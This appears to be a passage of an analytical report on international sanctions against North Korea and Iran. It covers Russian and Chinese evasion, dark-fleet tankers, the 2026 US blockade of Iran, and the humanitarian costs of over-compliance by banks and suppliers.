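In return, Russia sent North Korea at least one Pantsir air-defence vehicle and jamming equipment, according to MSMT governments. It also sent data on how North Korean missiles performed in Ukraine, which improved their guidance. Russia supplied refined oil too, which is easier to check. The BBC and the Open Source Centre estimated that North Korean tankers called at a terminal in Russia's far east 43 times between March and October 2024 and took on more than a million barrels, over twice the annual cap. Governments had reported only about 300,000 barrels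 to the sanctions committee for the whole year.

Russia also let North Korea make payments through rouble accounts at a bank in South Ossetia, a breakaway region of Georgia. This kept the payments out of reach of American banks.

Russia's change of alliance explains its conduct from 2023 far better than fatigue with the sanctions does. Russia had traded very little with North Korea, so it had lost almost nothing by enforcing them. Once it was fighting in Ukraine, it needed shells from North Korea that it could not easily buy elsewhere, and the embargo banned their sale. It also no longer had much interest in containing a country that was now its supplier and ally. The expected penalty for breaking the sanctions had fallen too, because the United States and Europe had already imposed most of the sanctions they could threaten Russia with.

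### China's different reasons

China, which did not need North Korean shells, abstained in the March 2024 vote on renewing the Panel's mandate. The abstention is only weak evidence that China wanted to keep the Panel, since Russia's veto made a Chinese one unnecessary. Still, only Russia was prepared to take responsibility for ending the Panel.

China's desire for stability on its border can explain both why it enforced sanctions in 2017 and why it later retreated from enforcing them. In 2017 war seemed possible, and sanctions offered a way to avoid it. After the 2018 summits that danger receded, and the sanctions themselves became more likely than war to cause North Korea's collapse.

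Rivalry with the United States explains some of China and Russia's conduct that a concern for stability does not. The two have blocked even Council statements about recent missile launches, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), though a statement would not damage North Korea's economy or send anyone across the border. China argues that the United States has raised tensions and offered North Korea too little incentive to negotiate. China may believe this, but the position also lets it avoid helping a rival that is strengthening its alliances in the region.

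China's enforcement has also weakened. It hosts an estimated 20,000 to 70,000 North Korean workers, although the Council required them all to leave by the end of 2019. About 10,000 to 20,000 went home between 2023 and 2025, but about 10,000 new ones arrived in the year to January 2026. North Korea's banned coal exports have rebounded through a shipping network in China and Russia, according to a South Korean human rights group cited in AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026).

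### Eleven governments in place of the Panel

Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* describes how the United States looked for another way to monitor the sanctions after the veto. In October 2024 the United States founded the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) with Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and South Korea. The team published a report on North Korea's military cooperation with Russia in May 2025, one on hacking and remote IT workers that October, and a third, *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions*, in September 2026.

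The MSMT can publish findings that the Panel could not. The Panel's eight experts included one from Russia and one from China, and both governments also sat on the committee that received the Panel's work. *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring*, published by the North Korea-focused website 38 North, says that Russia and China used these positions to keep their own firms' violations out of UN reports. They cannot do this with the MSMT's reports, and the Council cannot end the MSMT by failing to renew a mandate.

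However, Russian and Chinese experts had made the Panel's agreed findings more convincing by taking part. All eleven MSMT members oppose North Korea's weapons programme, and many of the team's claims rest on information from a single unnamed member, so outsiders cannot check them. The report on Russia is strongest where other evidence supports it, as with the missiles. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined debris in Ukraine and found a part marked "113", which probably means 2024 in North Korea's calendar.

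The MSMT also covers less than the Panel, which normally reported twice a year on all the sanctions. The MSMT has published three reports in about two years, each on a separate subject. It has not yet devoted a report to coal, for instance.

Its labour report still helps show where enforcement has failed. The team estimates that 35,600 to 101,280 North Koreans work abroad in at least 17 countries and earned their government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. It places 20,000 to 70,000 of them in China and 15,000 to 30,000 in Russia, where some build military drones and many hold student visas. Subtracting these leaves only 600 to 1,280 workers in all the other countries combined. The estimates are too rough to rely on heavily, but they suggest that most countries comply with the labour ban and that China and Russia, both permanent members of the Council, account for nearly all the violations.

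The hacking report covers income that needs no trading partner. North Korean hackers stole at least $1.65 billion in cryptocurrency between January and September 2025, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. The American government later put the year's total above $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). That is not far below the $2.4 billion in annual sales to China that North Korea lost between 2016 and 2018, but thieves cannot spend everything they steal. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* notes that the North Koreans involved in a 2024 theft of about $62.5 million from an online game struggled to move the money. It also criticises the MSMT for describing many laundering methods without showing how they connect, since knowing the connections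 would help banks decide where to act.

The MSMT has no power to list anyone under UN sanctions, so its findings matter mainly when governments act on them. In October 2026 the EU sanctioned three people and four organisations, including a North Korean missile technician sent to Russia and a large Russian property developer, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets alleged North Korea-Russia arms trade in expanded sanctions crackdown* (2026). Ten other European countries later aligned themselves with the decision. In Global Affairs Canada's *Joint Statement on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea (DPRK) Sanctions* (2026), the MSMT's eleven member governments and the EU said that the EU sanctions and similar American and Australian measures built on MSMT reporting. But much of the team's information comes from its own members, who could have acted on it without the team.

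Neutral governments are harder to reach. 38 North expected many of them to ignore the team, because its requests are not binding and answering might look like siding with the West. The MSMT has tried to reduce this problem by telling 35 governments about its labour findings before publication and offering to print their replies. Some Council members still seem to think it lacks a UN body's authority. The MSMT governments apparently agree, since they urged the Council in September 2026 to re-establish the Panel, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Joint Statement on Sanctions Evasion by North Korean Laborers* (2026).

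38 North also worried that members would go easy on China to protect their trade, and that Trump might neglect the team while seeking a deal with Kim. The labour report puts China first among the host countries, so the worry about China has not proved true there. Trump did suggest a meeting with Kim in November 2026, but left Asia without one, according to Euronews' *North Korea's leader highlights 'sovereignty' after rebuffing Trump offer for talks* (2026). The United States had signed the joint statement on sanctions weeks earlier.

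North Korea calls the MSMT a "ghost group" that interferes unlawfully in its economic ties (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings*). Russia had accused even the Panel, which included a Russian expert, of serving Western interests. The objection that the MSMT has no UN mandate is correct, but it is weak coming from Russia, which vetoed the renewal of the Panel's mandate.

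The UN sanctions committee still exists and amended an entry on its sanctions list on 13 November 2026, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026). It can therefore keep its legal records up to date, but the UN no longer has investigators to tell it what is happening.

### The weapons programme in 2026

In April 2026 Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, estimated that North Korea had "a few dozen" nuclear warheads. He said the country had made very serious advances and had probably built another uranium enrichment plant. In June North Korea revealed a new facility for making nuclear material, which South Korea judged to be an enrichment plant.

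North Korea has also made its missiles quicker to launch. It tested a solid-fuel intercontinental missile three times in 2023 and a newer model in 2024. Crews do not have to fuel such missiles just before firing, so an enemy has less time to find and destroy them. In March 2026 North Korea reportedly tested an improved engine for missiles that can reach the American mainland. It also put its first 5,000-ton destroyer into service that June.

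North Korea conducted all six of its nuclear tests and launched its first intercontinental missiles while China and Russia were still voting for sanctions, so the end of unanimity in the Security Council cannot explain how it got the bomb. Their later retreat probably made the arsenal easier to expand. Russia has also given North Korea data from the use of North Korean missiles in war, which sanctions had helped to keep it from getting.

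## Trading states and tanker fleets that carry sanctioned oil

China and Russia, both rivals of the United States, supply North Korea mainly for political reasons. But America's allies, whose companies wanted the business, have undermined American sanctions more often than its rivals have. Early's *Busted Sanctions* draws this conclusion from 96 episodes of American sanctions between 1950 and 2002.

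### Profit and patronage

Early uses the term "trade-based sanctions-busting" for private companies doing more business with the target because sanctions have made it lucrative. Their competitors have left, so they can charge the target more for its imports and pay it less for its exports. They don't need their government's help as long as it doesn't interfere.

In aid-based sanctions-busting, a government spends its own money to help the target hold out, as the Soviet Union did for Cuba. Early expected this to be rare because a government would do it only if it had a political stake in the dispute, money to spare and no profitable way to get the same result through trade.

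About two-thirds of the 96 sanctions episodes Early studied failed, and the failed ones lasted almost nine years on average. Early measured how much help each target received over the course of the sanctions. Even one trade-based sanctions buster sharply reduced the chance of success, and so did a surplus of foreign aid, while a sudden fall in aid raised it. Countries were most likely to become trade-based busters if they had large, open economies, were close to the target and already traded with it. Allies of the United States were also far more likely to become busters than other countries.

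Early argues that an alliance gives traders political cover. The United States hesitates to punish a government whose bases or votes it needs, as Jordan and Turkey found when they bought Iraqi oil. In terms of the participation condition, an ally can lose as much trade as any other state by enforcing sanctions, but it faces a smaller expected penalty for not enforcing them.

Whether sanctions-busting makes sanctions fail is less settled than who does the busting. *Why Busted Sanctions Lead to Broken Sanctions Policies*, the opening part of Early's book, reviews earlier studies that recorded only whether a target had a powerful patron at any time, most of which found no effect. Elena McLean and Taehee Whang found that sanctions worked more often when the target's main trading partners cut their trade, but that new trading partners made no difference. In reply, Early argues that these studies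 used one fixed score for a whole episode, although trade and aid rise and fall from year to year. That is a good reason to prefer his measure, but cause could also run the other way, because traders may invest in a target that they already expect to hold out.

South Africa abandoned apartheid despite sanctions-busting by other countries. Britain, West Germany, Italy and Japan all increased their trade with South Africa after the United States imposed sanctions in the mid-1980s, although all four had limited sanctions of their own. That trade may have delayed the end of apartheid.

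### The United Arab Emirates and Iran

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) became Iran's best-known sanctions buster even though it had good reasons to help contain Iran. In 1992 Iran claimed full sovereignty over three Gulf islands that the UAE also claims, and in 1994 the UAE signed a defence pact with the United States.

*Trading with Sanctioned States* (Early 2009) traces the trade to Dubai, the UAE's commercial centre. In the early twentieth century, Dubai's ruler attracted Persian pearl merchants by promising them duty-free trade. By some reports, roughly a quarter of Dubai's citizens were of Persian descent by 2005. When the United States cut off nearly all direct trade with Iran in 1995, Dubai's Persian merchants already had the contacts, warehouses and small wooden ships to carry American goods across the Gulf. American companies also moved to Dubai to get goods to Iran.

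The UAE's recorded exports to Iran grew steadily until 1999 and then rose sharply. Its imports of American goods rose even faster, well beyond what its own population could use. Some of those goods supplied American forces in the region, so the figures don't show how much went on to Iran. Much of the trade with Iran also went unrecorded.

Dubai's usefulness was clearest in 2012, when American and European sanctions kept Iran from bringing home its export earnings. Turkey was paying for Iranian gas in lira, so Iranians used the lira to buy gold, which no international sanctions covered. Turkish gold exports to Iran reached $1.8 billion in July and attracted bad publicity. In August Turkey sent $1.9 billion of gold to the UAE instead, up from $7 million the month before. Couriers carried much of it in their hand luggage, because each traveller could legally bring in 50 kilograms. Carrying all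 36 tons sent that month would have taken at least 720 trips. More than 200 ships left Dubai for Iran each day, and any of them could take the gold onward. The United States then passed a law against trading precious metals with Iran, which curbed Turkey's part in the scheme.

### Iranian oil in China

Since 2018, most of the oil Iran exports by tanker has gone to China. Front companies in third countries arrange many of the sales and payments. The US Treasury found that dozens of firms acting as fronts for Iran handled about $4 billion in 2024, according to FDD (2026), an American research group that favours pressure on Iran. Some were oil companies based in Singapore or the UAE. An old tanker typically takes the oil to waters off Malaysia, where a second ship collects it and carries it to China.

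The main buyers of Iranian oil are small independent refineries in Shandong province, known as teapots, which have about a fifth of China's refining capacity. They sell fuel in China for Chinese currency, so losing access to American banks does them little harm. A source at one refinery told Reuters that refiners already under American sanctions had kept processing Iranian oil, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US blockade cuts Iran oil exports, squeezing Chinese crude buyers*.

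Buyers of sanctioned oil rarely publish accurate figures, so the import figures below are estimates from Kpler, a company that tracks ships.

| Period | China's imports of Iranian crude (barrels a day) | Price against Brent, the world benchmark |
|---|---:|---|
| 2025 | 1,400,000 | – |
| June 2026 | 785,000 | – |
| July 2026 | 823,000 | about $3 below |
| 1–21 August 2026 | 534,000 | $3 below, then up to $2 above |

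The June figure was the lowest since February 2023, so China had bought more than that every month for over three years.

Estimates of the fleet's size also depend on the method. In *Charting the Uncharted*, Fernández-Villaverde, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for "dark" ships, meaning tankers that switch off their transponders to hide trade with Iran, Russia, Venezuela, Syria or North Korea. They had no reliable list of such ships to train a program on, so they used an algorithm that groups ships by behaviour, such as vanishing from tracking near sanctioned ports or at the same time as another ship close by. They estimated that the dark fleet averaged 555 tankers from 2017 to 2023, about a quarter of the world's crude tankers. Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, counted 669 tankers carrying Russian, Venezuelan and Iranian oil in January 2025. The two counts use different definitions, so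 the difference between them doesn't measure growth.

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues estimate that the dark fleet carried 9.3 million tonnes of crude a month, or about 2.2 million barrels a day. They attribute only 15% of it, roughly 340,000 barrels a day, to China. That share looks low compared with Kpler's numbers, even allowing for the earlier period the estimate covers. Transfers at sea may have hidden the final destination of many cargoes.

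### Who earns the discount

A refiner that buys at $3 below the benchmark saves $6 million on a cargo of two million barrels. At the volume China bought in 2025, that discount would save its refiners about $1.5 billion a year. Iran loses more than the refiners save, because it also has to pay front companies and compensate tanker owners for the risk of carrying the oil.

The discount on Iranian oil exists because few buyers will take it, so those that do can bargain hard. In August 2026 Iranian crude became scarce, and within a week sellers were asking up to $2 above the benchmark, a price at which refiners gain nothing from the sanctions.

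Countries that impose sanctions may also gain from the dark fleet. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues find that when sanctions tighten, dark shipments largely replace the lost official exports, so the world oil price hardly moves. Cheap oil also lowers costs in Chinese factories, which then sell cheaper parts to American and European companies. The researchers suggest that these gains could explain why governments have not pursued the dark fleet harder. They offer no direct evidence of that motive, although the American oil sanctions of 2012 openly depended on enough oil being available from other sources.

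### Listing ships one at a time

When the United States puts a tanker on its sanctions list, the owner can often give it a new name, flag and shell company, or buy another ship. C4ADS (2025), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, tracked one fleet of 56 tankers that carried sanctioned oil. The United States had listed 43 of them by May 2025, but C4ADS still compared the effort to a game of "whack-a-mole".

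Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an old tanker costs $30 million and earns an extra $3 million for each cargo of sanctioned oil. At six cargoes a year, it pays for itself in 20 months. If the United States takes two years to find the ship and add it to the sanctions list, the owner has already made a profit and can afford a replacement. Listing deters the owner only if it usually happens within the first 20 months.

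The best estimate of the effect comes from a study of Russian oil. *The Impact of Shadow Tanker Designations* (Katinas, Hilgenstock and Pavytska, 2026) compared 144 tankers that only the United States had listed with 195 that only the EU had listed, over the 180 days before listing and two 180-day periods afterwards. The table gives the results for crude oil.

| Measure | Listed by | Before | First period after | Second period after |
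|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Oil carried (million barrels a day) | United States | 1.71 | 0.44 | 1.02 |
| | EU | 2.06 | 1.53 | 1.02 |
| Average voyage (days) | United States | 20 | 38 | 39 |
| | EU | 25 | 30 | 31 |
| Voyages with a transfer at sea | United States | 3% | 73% | 50% |
| | EU | 5% | 8% | 6% |

Putting these ships on the US sanctions list cut the oil they carried by 74% at first, but they had regained nearly half of that loss by the second period. By then 85% of the oil travelled on ships flying the Russian flag, which American pressure could not take away from them. The ships also worked less efficiently. A tanker whose voyages take 39 days instead of 20 can carry only about half as many cargoes a year, so its owner needs nearly twice as many ships to move the same amount of oil.

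EU listing disrupted voyages much less, probably because the EU rarely threatens foreign ports and buyers. China and India kept accepting the ships. The volume still eventually fell by half, which is harder to explain. Only some of the ships had been listed long enough to appear in the second period, so the totals exaggerate the later fall if they do not adjust for this.

These figures cover only the listed ships. If other tankers picked up the cargoes, Russia's exports could have stayed the same while every number in the table got worse. Listing makes the trade slower and more expensive, but it can cut exports only when spare tankers run short. According to Lloyd's List, the United States, Britain and the EU had together listed 35% of the 669 dark-fleet tankers by January 2025, which left more than 400 unsanctioned.

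### North Korea's fuel

North Korea trades far less oil than Iran. The UN allows it 500,000 barrels of refined oil a year, a quarter of one supertanker's cargo. In 2025 China bought that much crude from Iran about every nine hours. So a few small tankers are enough to break the limit, and sanctioning hundreds of large ships would not prevent it.

Iran uses transfers at sea to hide where its oil came from, because it has to find a buyer, while North Korea's suppliers use them to hide where the fuel is going. Hiding the destination mattered less once Russia began to load North Korean tankers at its own terminal in 2024, since the supplier's government was then hiding the trade only from the UN.

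Early treats North Korea as a case of aid-based sanctions-busting. China supplied over 70% of North Korea's oil imports in some years, and the economists Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland put China's aid at $100 million to $200 million a year between 1990 and 2005. Russia's recent oil deliveries fit neither of Early's types neatly. Russia gets shells and soldiers in return, so the oil is not aid, but the gains go to the Russian state rather than to private traders.

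### War and blockade, 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. On 13 April the US Navy began to blockade Iran's ports. The United States lifted the blockade in June, after the two sides reached a draft understanding, and reimposed it on 13 July when the deal collapsed. (Some reports, including MarineLink's *US Cracks Down on Iran Oil Blockade, Threatening Action* (2026), give 14 July.)

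Iran's crude exports nearly stopped. As of 21 August, Kpler had seen no supertanker carry Iranian crude out through the Strait of Hormuz since mid-July, although ships with their transponders off are hard to track. United Against Nuclear Iran, an American campaign group, said in late October that it had found no loaded crude tanker that got past the navy. FleetLeaks' *Sanctioned Iranian Tanker Evades US Blockade, Delivers LPG to China* (2026) reports that the group counted about nine small tankers carrying petroleum gas that did.

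Reports on China's purchases of Iranian oil conflicted. Kpler's figures show imports 44% below the 2025 average in June and 62% below it in the first three weeks of August. But Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reported on 28 August that sales had been largely steady all year (*Iran's oil sales to China hold steady despite US economic war*, 2026).

Part of the disagreement arises because Iran could keep selling oil already at sea for a time after exports had stopped. By Kpler's count, Iran had about 105 million barrels on ships outside the blockade when the blockade resumed, and 80 million on 21 August. A US Treasury official said about 20 million were left by 8 October (Gardner and Psaledakis, 2026, *US imposes fresh sanctions on Iran's shadow fleet*). If the counts are comparable, Iran's customers received nearly a million barrels a day for almost three months while hardly any crude left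 Iran. Kpler's figures still show a large fall in deliveries, and Press TV had an obvious reason to deny it.

The blockade was only one cause. China's imports were already low in June, and IranOilGas Network's *Iran-China oil trade under pressure from weak demand and U.S. blockade*, which relays a Bloomberg report, also cites weaker Chinese demand and tighter sanctions.

On 8 October the United States sanctioned 17 more vessels. A Treasury official said this neutralised "the vast majority of the shadow fleet". But an analyst pointed out that Iran had by then delivered virtually all the oil it had at sea. The navy had already kept new cargoes from leaving, so the fall in exports is not evidence that the October sanctions worked.

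In November, the economist Robin Brooks noted in *The US Blockade of Iran Holds* (2026) that China's total crude imports were about two million barrels a day below their pre-war level, the same amount that Iran used to export. The match suggests that the missing oil was Iranian, but Iran was not the only supplier facing disruption. Gulf oil exports as a whole were still somewhat below their pre-war level that month, after two months of intense attacks on shipping, according to Reuters' *Gulf Oil Exports Edge Down in November as Ship Attacks Stay* (2026).

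By early December some oil was leaving Iran by land and sea, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Iranian Oil Is Trickling Through the U.S. Blockade of Hormuz* (2026). EconoTimes' *Iran Moves an Estimated 180 Energy Cargoes Around U.S. Blockade* (2026) valued the cargoes moved over recent months at about $1 billion. Iran's earlier exports of two million barrels a day would have earned that much in about a week at $70 a barrel.

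### Force in place of cooperation

Sanctions on Iranian oil relied on ports, registries, insurers, banks and refiners in many countries to turn the oil away, but enough of those in China accepted it to keep the trade going. Warships off Iran's coast did not depend on their cooperation and stopped the trade within weeks. Eight years of secondary sanctions had only pushed it into older ships and smaller refineries.

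The UN also used warships against Iraq in 1990, but they enforced an embargo that almost every government had accepted. In 2026 China, the largest buyer of the oil, rejected the sanctions, and the blockade did not change its position. In August some sellers thought they could ask Chinese refiners for more than the benchmark price, which suggests the refiners still wanted the oil. If the navy left, the trade would probably resume.

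Even with the blockade, the United States still depends on Iran's neighbours to stop goods moving overland, because warships in the Gulf cannot search trucks. Iran's first vice-president said in November that far more cargo was clearing the country's non-southern borders, according to Semblen's *US naval blockade of Iran, Iranian response*, a digest of news coverage. *Breakthrough ahead?* (Ben Ari, 2026) reported that the United States set up a task force that month to stop weapons and sanctioned goods crossing Iran's land borders and the Caspian Sea.

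One neighbour, the UAE, did change sides. On 18 August it announced that it had halted all trade and financial transactions with Iran, which had been its customer through four decades of American sanctions. American officials had pressed for this before, but this time Iran had attacked the UAE with hundreds of missiles and some 2,200 drones, by The Washington Institute's count (2026). For the UAE, the security benefit of enforcement now outweighed the trade it would lose.

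Even so, FDD's *Halting Trade With Iran Won’t Help UAE Combat Sanctions Evasion* (2026) argues that the ban on direct trade leaves a major source of Iran's revenue untouched. The UAE was also among the reported destinations of the cargoes that got past the blockade. *Preventing Iran’s Military Reconstitution*, from the American research institute CSIS, predicts that Iran will replace the UAE as a source of industrial goods by using routes through Pakistan and the Caspian and by buying more directly from China. This fits Early's warning that when one trading partner leaves, others are often ready to replace it.

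A blockade also shifts the burden of enforcement onto the lead state. By late November American forces had turned back 158 commercial ships and disabled six that refused to stop, and Iran was threatening to break the blockade by force. Brooks considers the blockade a success but thinks its best moment has passed. He argues that after the governing party's losses in the American midterm elections, Iran's leaders believe they only have to hold out until January. If he is right, the United States is the state most likely to tire of enforcement.

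## Humanitarian exemptions and over-compliance in Iran and North Korea

The American sanctions on Iran and the UN sanctions on North Korea both have exemptions for humanitarian goods, including medicine. Patients in both countries have still gone without treatment, sometimes because officials delayed a permit and sometimes because a bank or manufacturer refused legal business.

### Two kinds of exemption

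Case-by-case approval requires an aid group or company to ask permission to send particular goods and wait for an answer. A standing permission, or carve-out, removes the need to apply. The Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, describes a carve-out as a legally binding exception within the sanctions themselves.

Most aid to North Korea needs case-by-case approval from the Security Council's 1718 Committee, named after the resolution that created it. The United States once licensed sales of American medicine to Iran case by case too, but since October 2012 a standing permission has covered most of them.

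Case-by-case approval lets officials ask where a water pump is going before it ships, which matters if a weapons factory could use it. It also lets any member of the 1718 Committee block the shipment. A standing permission is quicker but gives officials less chance to notice diversion. Both kinds of approval only lift a prohibition, so a bank can still refuse the payment and a company can still refuse to sell.

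### One order of medicine for Iran

Suppose an importer in Tehran orders €1 million of a cancer drug from a European manufacturer. American and European law both allow the sale, and Iran's health ministry approves it. The importer then asks its Iranian bank to pay. If the United States has sanctioned that bank over terrorism, the exemption for medicine may not cover the payment, and the importer would then have to find another bank.

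The manufacturer's European bank has to decide whether to accept the payment, for which it would earn a fee of perhaps €10,000. If checking the importer, the hospital and the Iranian bank takes €15,000 of its lawyers' time, it loses €5,000 even with no risk of a penalty. It declines, as banks that fear for their American business usually do.

A second bank may agree, but the order also needs an intermediary bank, an insurer, a shipping line and the manufacturer. If each of these five firms is 80% likely to accept Iranian business, and they decide independently, the chance that all five accept is about 33%.

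The importer can try to pay another way. Cheraghali (2013), in *Impacts of international sanctions on Iranian pharmaceutical market*, reported that Iranian companies had to pay cash in advance or find money held abroad at very high risk. Such money may come through a currency dealer in a third country, and the manufacturer may refuse it because its source is unclear. If so, the order fails even though every government involved has allowed it.

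### Shortages after 2012

*The Impact of the Sanctions Made Against Iran*, one of the more careful studies of the 2012 sanctions, surveyed asthma medicines in forty Tehran pharmacies in the summer of 2012 and again a year later. At first 24 of the pharmacies (60%) could supply all the essential asthma medicines, but a year later only about 11 (28%) could. The availability of imported medicines fell by 19% and of Iranian-made ones by 42%.

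*Direct and indirect effects of economic sanctions on health* explains that Iranian-made medicines were vulnerable because their producers relied on imported raw materials. Price controls may have made the problem worse, since a producer that cannot raise its prices may stop making a drug when its ingredients become more expensive.

The asthma study compares the same market before and after the banking restrictions to try to isolate the effect of the sanctions. But several imported drugs were already in short supply in 2012, when some of those restrictions were in force, so the comparison may understate the damage. It may also overstate the damage, because Iran's currency, the rial, fell sharply between the two surveys and the study has no comparison group that experienced the same fall without the sanctions.

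A time-series study found reduced availability for 13 of 26 medicines. Because this method can compare the change with the earlier trend, it deals better with shortages that were already developing, but it cannot separate the effects of two shocks that happen at the same time. *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems*, a review covering low- and middle-income countries, calls the evidence for such shortages "scanty", though it finds a somewhat consistent picture for Iran.

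Broader claims rest on weaker evidence. *Addressing the impact of economic sanctions on Iranian drug shortages* (Setayesh and Mackey, 2016) puts the number of patients with limited access to treatment at about six million. This figure measures need and does not show how many would have had treatment without the sanctions. Another review, *Assessment of the Effects of Economic Sanctions on Iranians’ Right to Health*, cites a UN report that drugs for cancer, haemophilia and multiple sclerosis were inaccessible in 2012 and 2013, but the UN relied partly on local newspapers.

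The sanctions also caused part of the rial's fall, because they sharply reduced Iran's oil income. If the rial halves in value, a drug that costs €100 abroad costs an Iranian buyer twice as many rials. An exemption for medicine cannot prevent this, even if every bank cooperates. Part of the currency effect should therefore count in estimating what the sanctions did to patients, but none of it should count in judging whether the exemption worked. Much of the argument over Iranian medicine mixes up these two questions.

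Iran's government also made the shortages worse. At the end of 2012 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad dismissed his health minister, Marzieh Vahid-Dastjerdi, who had complained that her ministry was not getting the foreign currency set aside for medicine while luxury cars were still entering the country. None of these studies can show how much of the shortage her ministry could have prevented with that money.

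### Dressings and vaccines after 2018

The clearest case of over-compliance concerns epidermolysis bullosa, a rare inherited disease that makes the skin blister and tear. Iran has an estimated 800 to 1,200 patients, many of them children, according to JURIST's *UN Human Rights Experts to Iranian Butterfly Kids* (2021). They relied on special dressings from the Swedish company Mölnlycke, which stopped shipping them to Iran after the United States restored its sanctions.

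In March 2019 Mölnlycke wrote to an Iranian charity that it had decided not to do any business relating to Iran for the time being, including business allowed under exemptions from the American sanctions, according to Al Jazeera's *Iranians with rare disease dying under US sanctions*. UN human rights experts called this over-compliance in October 2021, as UN News reported in *Over-compliance with US sanctions hurting Iran’s ‘butterfly kids’* (2021). They said many banks and medical companies behaved the same way "out of fear of potential penalties", according to The New Arab's *Fear of sanctions a risk for Iran health rights* (2021).

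This case separates over-compliance from the other causes better than the pharmacy surveys do. A weak rial would have made the dressings expensive, and a badly run ministry might have ordered too few, but neither explains a letter from the supplier refusing all Iranian business. UNICEF later bought Mölnlycke dressings through its supply centre in Copenhagen and sent 5.8 tonnes to Iran. Evidently, the dressings could reach patients legally if an organisation that the manufacturer and the banks trusted handled the purchase.

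The number of deaths is much less certain. The Iranian Center for International Criminal Law (2021), which represents some of the patients and brought a complaint against Mölnlycke, says nearly 30 patients died after sales stopped. Severe forms of the disease often kill children even with good care, so without the death rate from earlier years, the figure does little to show how many deaths the halt in sales caused. The extra pain from using ordinary bandages on open wounds is easier to attribute to the decision to stop sales.

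The effect of sanctions on Iran's supply of Covid-19 vaccines is harder to judge. *U.S.-Imposed Economic Sanctions on Iran in the COVID-19 Crisis* reports that the American government said nothing in its sanctions stopped Iran from buying vaccines through COVAX, an international purchasing scheme, while Iranian officials said they had no way to pay. Both statements can be true. But Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, also reduced the supply by banning American and British vaccines in January 2021, a decision unrelated to banking problems.

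### The Swiss payment channel

Switzerland tried to solve the payment problem with its Humanitarian Trade Arrangement. A Swiss-based company that sells food or medicine to Iran gives the Swiss government details of its customers and payments. In return, the US Treasury assures the company's bank that it can process the payments without breaking American rules. A trial in January 2020 covered €2.3 million of cancer and transplant drugs, more than four times the value of INSTEX's only transaction.

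The arrangement opened fully on 27 February 2020. On the same day, the United States fixed a gap in its own exemption. It had put Iran's central bank under terrorism sanctions in September 2019, and the existing permission for medicine did not clearly cover payments involving a bank under such sanctions.

The Swiss approach directly addressed banks' fear of penalties, which suggests that American officials could have reduced over-compliance earlier by giving such assurances more freely. But Iran still needed funds outside the country that it could move to Switzerland, and American sanctions had frozen or restricted much of what it held abroad. The arrangement also covered only companies based in Switzerland, so it could not have helped the patients who needed Swedish dressings.

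### Waiting for the 1718 Committee

Most aid to North Korea needed no special permission until the Council banned exports of machinery and metal to the country in December 2017. Officials read the ban as covering anything with a metal part. A list compiled by the UN's panel of experts included syringes, ambulances, ultrasound machines and irrigation equipment, according to *The Human Costs and Gendered Impact of Sanctions on North Korea* (Féron, Eriksson Fortier et al., 2019).

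The 1718 Committee approved 15 exemptions in 2018 and 38 in 2019, according to the specialist news site NK News, which also mentions complaints of American obstruction in 2018. The panel examined 25 requests and found months-long delays for water systems, ambulances and emergency childbirth equipment. A French aid group that applied in February waited until August for approval of three food projects.

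Even approved projects could fail, because exemptions lasted six months and aid groups typically needed nine to twelve to raise money, buy the goods and deliver them. A change of supplier or shipping route could also make an exemption invalid. Waiting times fell after the Committee issued guidelines in August 2018, which it revised in November 2020. In January 2021 it granted a South Korean project a nine-month exemption (NK News, *UN approves first humanitarian sanctions exemption for North Korea in 2021*, 2021).

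Payments were a separate obstacle. The banking channel that UN agencies used to fund their work in North Korea collapsed in September 2017, three months before the metal ban, and the agencies had to find ways to keep working without it. Fida, a Finnish aid group, ended its programme in 2019 and said that financial sanctions had made its projects "impossible".

Each Committee member still holds a veto despite the better guidelines. In 2025 the Committee left 17 projects on hold for about nine months, although all had previously received exemptions and only needed extensions. It approved them in February 2026. The United States apparently caused the delay, according to Asia Business Daily's *UN Grants Sanctions Exemptions for Some Projects on North Korea*. Dhaka Tribune's *UN to give sanction exemptions on North Korea aid projects* (2026) also reports that Washington blocked the approvals.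 Internazionale's *UN Security Council to exempt sanctions on humanitarian aid for North Korea* (2026) cites a South Korean newspaper's report that President Trump personally agreed to the change.

Trump was trying to restart talks with North Korea at the time, so the United States may have released the aid as a diplomatic gesture. If so, it was using the exemptions as a bargaining tool, which is hard to reconcile with the Council's statements that the sanctions are not meant to harm civilians.

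### Estimating deaths from delayed aid

Féron and colleagues estimate that delays and funding shortfalls in four UN programmes led to 3,968 preventable deaths in 2018. They took the number of people each programme had planned to help but did not reach, and applied published estimates of how much that kind of help reduces mortality.

| Programme | People not reached | Estimated deaths | Deaths attributed to exemption delays |
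|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Treatment for severe malnutrition | 5,000 | 1,650 | 223 |
| Vitamin A | 83,565 | 343 | 46 |
| Water and sanitation | 91,891 | 703 | 95 |
| Emergency kits for childbirth | 337,750 | 1,272 | 172 |
| Total | 518,206 | 3,968 | 535 |

For the last column, the researchers assumed that agencies worked at half capacity during the 99 days of the year they spent, on average, waiting for exemptions. Multiplying 3,968 by 99/365 and then by one half gives about 538, which rounding within the programmes reduces to 535. The result depends directly on the assumption of half capacity, and the calculation includes no measurement to support it. If agencies had lost a quarter of their capacity instead, the figure would be about 270.

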